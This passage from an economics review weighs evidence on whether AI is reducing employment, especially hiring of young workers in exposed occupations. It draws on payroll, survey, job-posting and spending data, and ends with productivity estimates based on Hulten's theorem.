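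It seems unlikely that all displaced entrants moved into less exposed occupations. Employment in those occupations grew by between 5% and 16% in every age group, with no clear pattern by age, so young workers' 10% growth looks ordinary. If displaced entrants had crowded into these jobs, young workers' employment there would probably have grown faster than older workers'. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, although this measure misses graduates who go straight into less exposed work, such as a restaurant job. They also note that some entrants may have found exposed work at firms outside the sample, such as small start-ups.

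### Hiring instead of dismissals

Employment in a group can shrink because more people leave or because fewer join. Since 2022, both hiring and separations (people leaving a firm for any reason) have slowed at every age and level of exposure. Among young workers, separations slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised separations in the exposed occupations. The difference in employment between the two groups comes from hiring. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

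Employment in an age group as narrow as 22 to 25 can fall quickly without any dismissals. Suppose a firm employs 100 people in this group, 25 of each age, and nobody quits or is dismissed. Each year 25 of them turn 26 and leave the group but keep their jobs, and the firm hires 25 new 22-year-olds. If the firm cuts hiring to 22 a year, it will have 88 workers in the group after four years, a drop of 12%, about as much as in the ADP data.

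This arithmetic also suggests that experienced workers may seem safe simply because they already had their jobs when hiring slowed. If so, the shortfall should move up the age range as the smaller groups of recruits get older. There may be an early sign of this among 26- to 30-year-olds. In the firms observed since 2021, their employment grew about 7 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. In the firms observed since 2018, the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant.

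A general hiring slowdown could produce some of the same pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more workers in them start at 22 or later, and a slowdown reduces hiring just as they enter the age group. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Their most specific evidence for an effect of AI comes from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. They scored each occupation for automating use, where people hand over a task, for complementary use, where people work on it with Claude, and for overall use, then entered all three scores in one regression. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automating use, while the other two scores had no significant effect. The automation estimate shrank to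 about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and almost vanished for older workers. For workers aged 41 to 49, complementary use went with growth about 2 points faster.

Interest rates don't obviously explain why the decline would depend on whether people hand tasks to Claude or work through them together. The scores are rough, though, because they describe conversations rather than whole jobs, and the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, well after the decline began. The decline among exposed young workers was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most for their size, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth, but those states may have other things in common, such as large technology sectors.

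Pay has changed much less than employment. Starting salaries for young recruits are not clearly related to exposure. The records cover only base pay, so they would not include any cuts to bonuses or share awards, and these forms of pay are largest in the most exposed jobs.

### Doubts about the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. The two groups had already diverged before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, probably because office work continued through the pandemic. It has since fallen about 30 points by the same measure, leaving it about 17 points below where it started.

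The researchers reply that the exposed group was back at roughly its 2018–19 position by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap kept widening for more than three years, including a period when interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall. This is good evidence against a post-pandemic correction, but weaker evidence against another slow change that began in the pandemic, such as remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners.

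According to *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after US interest rates rose in March 2022 but before ChatGPT existed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their study, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. The later date fits AI much better as the cause, since few firms could have replaced a junior employee with the chatbots of early 2023.

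They also tested the rival explanations one at a time. The main estimate was a difference of 17.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates changed it only to 17.8, and controlling for remote work reduced it to 15.2. The interest-rate measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software firms. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference. Five other exposure scores gave similar results, which is reassuring given how much scores differ between raters.

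Controlling for education changed the estimate most. When the researchers compared occupations with a similar share of graduates, the difference halved to about 9 points and was only marginally significant. In the firms observed since 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was not significant. The researchers argue that AI may affect employment through education, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, the control removes part of AI's real effect. If instead the pandemic harmed the education of recent graduates, or something else hurt graduate jobs, the lower figure is closer to the truth.

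These data can't separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar jobs to compare. A better test uses only occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so education can't be the whole explanation. Exposure made much less difference in occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees.

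The last problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap for young workers was 13.2 percentage points in ADP but only 2.2 in the survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration, where the most exposed fifth did worse in ADP and much better in the survey.

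The researchers note that the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, partly to count migrants better, so totals from different years are hard to compare. With unweighted counts, the survey gap roughly doubles to 4.7 points, still far smaller than the gap in ADP's data. The 19% is therefore best read as describing large employers' offices, and it probably overstates the effect on young workers in the whole economy, perhaps by a lot.

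The best-known figure from the earlier versions, a 16% relative decline, isn't comparable with the current 19% because it came from a regression that compared occupations within the same firm, to remove shocks that hit whole firms. After the researchers improved their data, these within-firm estimates still mostly showed a decline but became more sensitive to the details of the method. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this raises fair questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. They now lead with the simple ratio, by which the shortfall grew from 15% in the July 2025 data to 19% eleven months later.

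### Unemployment among exposed workers

If employers were replacing exposed workers in large numbers, those workers' unemployment rate should rise faster than other people's. In Anthropic's report of March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory tested this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared the 25% of workers with the highest observed exposure, a measure that counts tasks people already do with Claude, to the 30% with none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has risen only slightly since ChatGPT's release, and the rise could be due to chance.

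The method would detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate, but it could miss a smaller one. It would clearly show a recession for office workers that doubled the group's rate from 3% to 6%, as the 2007–2009 recession doubled the national rate. The group is a quarter of a labour force of roughly 170 million, so one point is over 400,000 people. SIEPR's review, which used a different exposure score, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 points for the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points for the least exposed.

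The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, reasoning that a technology that reorganises work must eventually change which jobs people hold. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's 14 October analysis found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

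A tracker of this kind is a good check on claims that AI is already transforming the labour market, but it would probably miss the shortfall in the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, 57% of them had exposed jobs, and the number of those jobs fell by 11%. The loss is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes over three and a half years.

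Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to study the group most likely to be affected, people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They looked at June, July and August 2026, the time of year when recent graduates are most likely to be looking for work. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers. They also compared these graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

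Fairlie and Wu found no spike in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 and no significant rise relative to either comparison group. Official unemployment counts only people who have recently looked for a job, so they also counted graduates who said they wanted one but weren't searching. Including these "sidelined unemployed" adds almost 2 percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly either. When Fairlie and Wu split graduates by occupation, they found some evidence that unemployment was higher where remote work was more available, which supports remote work as a rival explanation.

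This result is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in graduate hiring in 2026, but easier to reconcile with a gradual decline. The baseline covers the four summers from 2022 to 2025, so it would already include part of a problem that had been building since 2023. On the payroll measure, the shortfall grew by only 4 points between July 2025 and June 2026, and many young graduates, such as nurses and teachers, don't work in exposed occupations. The survey is also small. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to repeat their analysis with it, the figures for young workers in particular occupations were very noisy.

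Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR's review. Unemployment has also risen for most other groups, and Fairlie and Wu's comparisons are designed to remove this shared increase.

### Slower hiring with flat unemployment

The payroll and unemployment results can both be true, even though they appear to conflict. Someone counts as unemployed in an exposed occupation only if they are out of work, are looking for work and have had an exposed job before. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer has no previous occupation to report, so a comparison of unemployment among programmers and cooks leaves that person out. Many others who miss out on exposed jobs don't become unemployed, because they stay in education, keep their student job or take another kind of work.

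Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured hiring, counting the people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month in exposed and unexposed occupations. The rate for unexposed occupations stayed at about 2% a month. The rate for exposed occupations has fallen by 14% on average since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022, a barely significant change. They found no such fall among older workers and no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. The survey is separate from ADP's records, so their agreement on hiring gives the result some support, although people make more mistakes when reporting job changes than when reporting whether they have a job.

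Fairlie and Wu avoid part of the problem because they define their group by age and education, so they don't need a previous occupation. This makes their result better evidence that graduates are not ending up without work. It can't show whether graduates are ending up in worse jobs, because a graduate serving coffee counts as employed.

US figures for autumn 2026 show that unemployment is a poor measure of hiring. Employment grows by the difference between hires and departures, which are both much larger than the growth itself. In October, employers hired 5.4 million people while 5.2 million left their jobs, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). If hires fell by 4% and departures stayed the same, employment would stop growing even though no more people were leaving their jobs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead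 of Fed Meeting* (2026) reports that hires fell by 104,000 that month, or about 2%.

In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. That is about one person in a thousand. If a labour force of 1,000 includes 41 unemployed people and one of them stops looking for work, 40 of 999 are unemployed and the rate falls from 4.1% to 4.0%, although nobody has found a job.

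Some economists think the problem is a shortage of workers. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one. But a shortage would normally push up pay, and hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. That points to weak demand for workers, though not to AI in particular. The sectors that lost the most jobs in November were leisure and hospitality, and transport and warehousing, where language models can do little of the work.

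Longer trends are more consistent with an effect from AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimating that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implied. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". But the earlier trend is a weak guide to what employment would have been without AI. Firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and the researchers name this and higher interest rates as possible causes.

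By contrast, Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that finance and professional services, two fields where AI can do a lot, led October's rise in job openings. But the hiring rate did not change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they have less intention of filling.

Hiring is probably a better signal of AI's early effects than layoffs, because firms can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone. But it is noisier, since interest rates and business confidence also affect hiring before layoffs. Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that the next big test will come with a recession, which would give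 firms a reason to adopt AI on a large scale. She would then look for large changes in the mix of jobs and longer unemployment among people who had held exposed jobs.

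## Employment effects: comparing firms

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI, but payroll records can't show whether the employers that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Two insurers may employ the same kinds of analyst and use AI very differently. Economists can therefore compare the change in jobs at firms that use AI, or whose business is sensitive to it, with the change at other firms.

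The main difficulty in comparing firms is that they choose whether to adopt AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared 10,433 US firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work with about 270,000 that had not. The adopters had 546 employees on average, and the other firms had 108. About half the adopters were in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the other firms. Because of these differences, the adopters might have grown faster, or cut back more sharply after the pandemic, even without AI.

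Adoption at one firm can also change employment at another. Suppose two accounting firms have 100 staff each, and one uses agents to lower its fees and win clients from the other. It grows to 105 while its rival shrinks to 95. Comparing them suggests that AI raised employment growth by 10 percentage points, although their total employment hasn't changed. If the adopter instead stops paying an outside bookkeeper, the comparison misses the loss because the bookkeeper was never on its payroll. And if both firms stop recruiting because they expect agents to do the work soon, the comparison shows no effect. Economists call this last problem the "missing intercept", because comparing two groups can't reveal a change that both share.

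### The agentic beta

Hardly any data show which firms use agents, or how much. Borri and colleagues therefore infer each firm's sensitivity to agents from its share price. They start with the weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, the series that rose so steeply from late 2025. For each listed US firm, they then use 26 weeks of data to fit

firm's return = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × market return + error

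where both returns are measured above a risk-free rate. The market term removes the effect of general rises and falls in share prices. The coefficient β is the firm's agentic beta. Token growth is very uneven, with a weekly standard deviation of about 36%. If a firm's shares did 0.4% better than the market would predict in weeks when agent use grew 36% faster than usual, its beta would be about 0.011 (0.4 / 36).

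A high beta means that a firm's shares tend to rise when agent use grows. Investors may expect such a firm to save on labour or sell more, or the firm may supply the AI industry. Makers of consumer durables have the highest average beta. Health companies have the lowest, and their shares do about 0.5% worse than expected from the overall market's movements when agent use grows by one standard deviation more than usual.

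Borri and colleagues matched the betas to job advertisements from the data company Lightcast. Their sample has 34.8 million postings by 1,784 listed firms, about 18% of all US postings in the data between January 2022 and July 2026. They measured growth by comparing each firm's average monthly postings over the following six or nine months with its average over the previous three. A beta one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.11% lower posting growth over six months and 3.20% lower over nine, after controlling for industry and for characteristics such as size, profitability and recent share performance.

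A firm's share price and its recruitment might both respond to the same news, such as a plan to cut staff. To reduce this problem, the researchers fixed each firm's beta as of 26 September 2025, three days before Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, and tracked its job postings afterwards. Before the release, a firm's beta had no clear relation to its posting growth. After it, firms with higher betas posted fewer jobs than expected in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. A beta one standard deviation higher predicted 4.73% lower posting growth over six months.

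The estimated drop in job advertisements shrinks to 4.15% when the researchers also include each firm's sensitivity to all kinds of AI use, which by itself predicted no significant change. For an average firm, that is about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006. The table breaks this estimate down by type of job.

| Type of posting | Share of postings | Posting growth per standard deviation of beta, over six months |
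|---|---|---|
| Senior titles | 11% | −0.4% (could be chance) |
| All other titles | 89% | −4.5% |
| Six or more years' experience | 22% of those stating a minimum | +1.5% (could be chance) |
| Up to five years' experience | 78% of those stating a minimum | −4.9% |
| Expects use of AI tools | 2% | −0.2% (could be chance) |
| Doesn't mention AI tools | 98% | −5.2% |

The slowdown is concentrated in non-senior jobs, but these make up almost nine in ten postings and include mid-career jobs. Postings with junior titles did not slow significantly more than the rest. The results are better evidence that senior jobs avoided the slowdown than that beginners were affected most.

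Advertised pay did not fall either. It was about 0.6% higher over six months per standard deviation of beta, which could be due to chance. This figure averages all advertisements that stated a salary, so it also changes with the mix of jobs. If a firm with 90 advertisements at $60,000 and ten at $120,000 drops 4.5% of the lower-paid ones, its average rises by about 0.4%, although no job pays more. A small cut in pay for junior jobs could therefore go unnoticed.

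### From a beta to a headcount

Borri and colleagues searched companies' official filings to check whether firms with a high beta are more likely to use agents. In an average six-month period, 5.5% of firms mentioned AI agents, and a firm with a beta one standard deviation higher was 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so. The link is statistically significant, and the researchers found a similar one in what managers said on earnings calls. But beta is a poor predictor for any single firm, since the regression accounts for less than 1% of the variation in which firms mention agents. A firm can also discuss agents without using them, or use them without telling its shareholders.

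The pattern across jobs suggests that the beta may capture something about firms besides their use of agents. That would be a more serious problem than noise in the beta, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small. Production and transport jobs involve physical work that a software agent can't do, yet their estimated slowdown after the release was 2.8%, about the same as the 2.7% for sales and office jobs. Postings in the occupations that the 2023 exposure scores rank highest slowed no more than other postings. The slowdown was small among technology and telecoms firms, where one would expect a coding agent to matter first, and largest in health, at 6.7%.

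Borri and colleagues interpret these results as a widespread effect of agents on labour demand. Firms that expect large savings might hold back on all recruitment while they decide how to reorganise. But high-beta firms might instead have slowed their hiring that autumn for an unrelated reason. Either explanation fits the fact that senior postings held up, because a cautious firm may keep recruiting the few people it finds hardest to replace.

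Postings also measure hiring imperfectly. A firm can advertise a job and never fill it, or fill one without advertising. It also needs fewer advertisements when fewer of its staff leave. The regressions appear to count every firm equally, whether it posts ten jobs a month or thousands, so 4.73% is not the fall in total jobs on offer.

The figure is also a difference in growth between firms. When the researchers divided firms into four groups by beta, average postings over the six months after the release rose by 1.4% in the lowest group and fell by 6.3% in the highest. Over nine months, they rose by 7.1% in the lowest group and fell by 1.3% in the highest. Most of the nine-month gap therefore came from low-beta firms posting more jobs, while high-beta firms posted about as many as before.

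The effect on headcount would be even smaller at first. Suppose a firm with 1,000 staff replaces 200 leavers a year, posting one advertisement for each. Over six months, 4.73% fewer advertisements would mean about five fewer recruits, or 0.5% of staff. The loss would grow if the slowdown lasted for years, but the data cover only nine months after the release.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records come closer to showing which firms use AI. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked the AI spending of 21,559 US firms on the Ramp platform to staff numbers that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and ranked adopters by AI spending per employee in those first months.

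In the top third of adopters, headcount was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption than at comparable firms that adopted later, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. This is good evidence that buying a lot of AI doesn't usually make a firm shrink within two years.

It is much weaker evidence that AI caused the hiring. Kharazian and colleagues report that adopters were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so they compared them with firms that adopted later. The gains were even larger compared with firms that never adopted, as one would expect if growing firms are the most eager to buy AI. For example, a start-up might buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month because it had just raised money from investors.

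*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) reduces this bias for an earlier period, 2010 to 2023. Some universities began producing many more AI graduates than others, and firms that had long recruited from those universities could adopt AI more easily. The paper uses only the differences in adoption predicted by these recruiting ties. It estimates that adoption raised firms' revenue, profits, productivity and employment. The method assumes that the ties affected growth only through AI, which may not be quite true, because a university that trains many AI specialists probably trains good engineers too.

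The study also compared occupations within firms, using résumés to identify what each firm used AI for and which tasks those uses resembled. An occupation's share of its firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years for each standard deviation increase in its tasks' average exposure to AI. When AI heavily affected only a few tasks, workers could put more time into the others, as an analyst might if expense forms were automated, and the share rose by about 7.5%.

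The highly paid jobs most exposed to AI shrank by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed jobs in the same firm. But these jobs were more common in firms that adopted AI and grew, and this growth slightly more than offset the loss. Food preparation workers lost employment share even though AI barely affected their tasks, because their employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

This is the best evidence from firms against premise 5, since extra demand did absorb the labour saved. But the data end in 2023 and mostly concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict sales or detect fraud. An agent that can take over most of an analyst's tasks resembles the case where the occupation shrinks, and the firm would need to grow more to offset the decline.

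### Danish workplaces

Denmark allows a more detailed comparison, because its statistical office can link survey answers to official records of everyone's pay and hours. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and customer support staff. They compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots with those that didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

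Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change relative to other workplaces, and the estimates rule out a change of more than 2%. Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar colleagues who didn't, but this gap predated chatbots. Their pay did not change after chatbots arrived, even among daily users and people who said they saved more than an hour a day.

Young people's share of jobs has fallen in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the US, but it fell about equally at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. Even if the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged it had each suffered the largest loss consistent with the estimates, that would explain only 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall.

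The survey also suggests why no effect showed up in the records. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones. Over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI's output or checking that its use followed the rules. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

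Humlum and Vestergaard tried to rule out a loss shared by both groups. The 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of people who didn't use chatbots said AI had not affected their pay. However, they acknowledge that employers, whether or not they had adopted AI, may have frozen junior hiring in anticipation of it. Their records also end in December 2024, when agents accounted for almost none of the AI use on OpenRouter. The study is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on jobs in their first two years, but it doesn't measure the effects of agents.

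### Junior staff at adopting firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger found a different result for the US. Their data, like those of Kharazian and colleagues, come from Revelio Labs' online profiles. Junior employment at adopting firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell about 9% relative to the other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. The decline in junior employment came mainly from reduced hiring. Fewer juniors also left the adopting firms, so dismissals can't explain the decline.

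After ChatGPT's release, firms that adopted AI tended to drop the tasks most exposed to it from advertisements for junior jobs but not senior ones, although this result was only marginally significant. It suggests that AI took over some beginners' work, as task-based theories predict.

The timing is hard to explain, however. Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old and most of the firms counted as adopters had not yet advertised for an AI specialist. The researchers suggest, but can't directly test, that employers cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. If employers expected too much of AI, the cuts could be temporary.

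A second test is more convincing on timing. Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first AI job advertisement. Junior employment had not diverged before the advertisement, but it started to fall about two quarters later and was down 8% after eight. The researchers also controlled for changes within each industry and found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates. Still, a firm that decides to reorganise might hire an AI specialist and cut its trainee intake as parts of the same plan.

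Junior employment was 12% higher in the Ramp data, unchanged in Denmark, and about 9% lower among US firms that recruit AI specialists. The three studies define adoption very differently. Encouraging people to use a chatbot changes less than recruiting someone to rebuild how the work gets done, which could explain why the Danish study found no change. The comparison groups also differ. The increase in the Ramp study appears only among the heaviest spenders and is relative to firms about to adopt, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison group consists mostly of firms that never adopted. Established firms are quite possibly training fewer people while fast-growing technology firms hire at every level.

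### Freelancers

A firm can keep all its staff and still pay fewer people if it ends contracts with outside workers. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens tracked spending by firms that use Ramp from 2021 to 2025. The share going to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

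The firms that had relied most on freelancers cut their share of spending on them the most, by about 15 percentage points relative to those that had relied on them least. They also moved more of their spending to AI. This is consistent with firms replacing freelancers with AI, but the share can fall even if freelance spending doesn't. If a firm keeps spending $8,000 on freelancers while its total spending grows from $10,000 to $40,000, the share drops from 80% to 20%. Growth in total freelance spending did turn negative by the third quarter of 2024, so the overall decline is real, but how much of it AI caused is less certain.

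A firm could appear in both Ramp studies if it replaced a freelance copywriter with a chatbot and then hired two sales staff. A study of the firm's headcount would record only the two new jobs.

### What employers say

Employers increasingly give AI as a reason for layoffs. HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* reports that Snap, Cisco and Block all cited it when announcing job cuts. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, used it to justify laying off 40% of his staff. By June 2026, AI had become the leading reason employers gave for job cuts, according to an Outlook Business article cited by SIEPR.

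Such statements are poor evidence that AI caused the layoffs. SIEPR suggests that some companies are cutting jobs to free up cash to invest in AI or to correct for hiring too many people during the pandemic, so AI may be blamed even when it isn't doing the work. Telling investors that AI has made the firm more efficient also sounds better than admitting to overstaffing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, although he has an interest in AI not being blamed.

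Announcements also leave out the least visible cuts. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are clearer in merged roles and in jobs left unfilled.

Surveys cover a wider range of employers. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a mandatory Census Bureau survey, 83% of firms using AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 10% said it had led them to expand and 6% to cut. Those answers date mostly from before modern chatbots, but more recent Census data cited by SIEPR are similar. Only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, split evenly between gains and losses. Managers may not know how many people they would have employed without AI, but they would probably notice if it had replaced a large group of workers.

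An even split can still hide losses for particular workers. Chequer and colleagues linked the survey to tax records for firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022. On average, the most exposed workers' pay grew 2% to 3% faster than their colleagues'. But at firms that said AI had reduced their workforce, exposed workers' pay fell behind by roughly 6% to 7%.

The Swedish payments company Klarna is a well-known case of a firm that replaced human work with AI and then partly reversed the decision. In February 2024, it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person, while the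 assistant continued to handle most of the chats.

The figure of 700 was Klarna's own estimate of the work the assistant did, not a count of dismissals. The assistant probably handled the simpler questions first, so the chats left for people would have been harder and slower than average. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's support staff, so even a large loss of support work would hardly have changed Klarna's own headcount. A researcher comparing that headcount with those of other payments companies could easily have concluded that the assistant replaced nobody.

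## Economy-wide effects: output, wages and labour's share of income

Comparisons between firms miss changes that affect every firm at once, such as a general pause in hiring. National statistics include these changes but have no comparison group, because nobody can observe a US economy without AI. Economists therefore also add up the savings from AI on individual tasks to estimate how much more the whole economy could produce.

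### Hulten's theorem

The usual way to add up the savings is a rule that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of the economy becomes more productive, overall productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's share of the economy. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%.

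For a whole set of industries, *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) writes the theorem as

growth in total factor productivity = (M₁/Y) γ₁ + (M₂/Y) γ₂ + …

where γ is the productivity growth of an industry, M is its output and Y is GDP. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The weights add up to more than 1 because industries sell to one another, so the steel in a car counts in the output of both the steel industry and the car industry.

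For AI, economists apply the same idea to tasks and count each task once:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of the economy × average cost saving

If invoicing uses 1% of the economy's labour and capital and AI halves its cost, 0.5% of the economy's resources become free to make something else. The theorem describes an economy that has fully adjusted, so it assumes that people who no longer send invoices find other work, and therefore that premise 5 of the argument for falling employment is false. If those people stayed unemployed, output per hour would still rise but total output would not. A large gain from this formula is therefore not evidence about whether jobs will disappear.

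### From 4.6% of tasks to 0.66% of output

The best-known use of the formula for AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first released in 2024. It starts from the 2023 exposure scores, which put about 20% of the economy's tasks within reach of AI. A study of computer vision had found that only 23% of the exposed work was worth automating, because custom systems were expensive to build. Acemoglu assumed the same would hold for AI in general over ten years, so 4.6% of all tasks would be worth automating (0.199 × 0.23).

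For the saving, he averaged the early trials of chat assistants, which found gains of 14% in customer support and 40% in writing. That gives 27% of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the work, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%. The gain in total factor productivity is then

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66% over ten years

or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this could be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder ones brought the figure below 0.53%.

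The result depends heavily on the 23% figure. If the same saving applied to all the exposed tasks, which make up about 20% of the economy, the gain would be 2.9%, more than four times as large.

### Newer inputs

All three inputs to Acemoglu's estimate look different now. The exposure figure has become less certain, since three 2025 models applying the same rubric gave estimates of the average occupation's exposure ranging from 14% to 51%. If those were shares of the economy's tasks, combining them with Acemoglu's other inputs would give gains of about 0.5% to 1.7%.

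The 23% is probably too low for language models. A firm that wants a camera to inspect its products may have to pay for a system that does nothing else, but it can rent a general-purpose agent by the token and use it for hundreds of tasks. The saving has also grown, at least on office tasks like those in GDPval. A professional who tries the best models first would work about 1.9 times as fast, which cuts the time by 47%. If labour is a little over half of total cost, that saves about 25% of the total. As a rough illustration, if firms used AI for half the exposed tasks (the half is a guess) at that saving, the gain would be about 2.5% over ten years.

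*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same formula and gets a much higher figure, 19.9% over ten years. It multiplies the share of tasks (19.9%) by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. The paper draws on experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models, and projects the gains from further scaling.

The estimated gain equals the share of tasks, which suggests an error. Multiplying 175.1% by 57% gives almost exactly 100%, so the calculation treats a fifth of the economy's work as becoming free, including the equipment and office space it uses. The 175.1% appears to be a gain in output, but the formula needs a cost saving. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 36% of the time for each item, so the labour saving is 64%. Using that figure reduces the estimated gain to 7.2%.

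| Calculation | Share of tasks | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Same saving, all exposed tasks | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| GDPval saving, half the exposed tasks | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| *Scaling Laws*, with a 64% labour saving | 19.9% | 36% | 7.2% |
| *Scaling Laws*, as published | 19.9% | 100% | 19.9% |

Even 7.2% assumes that employers use AI for every exposed task within ten years. With Acemoglu's 23%, it would be about 1.7%.

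### Large changes and new products

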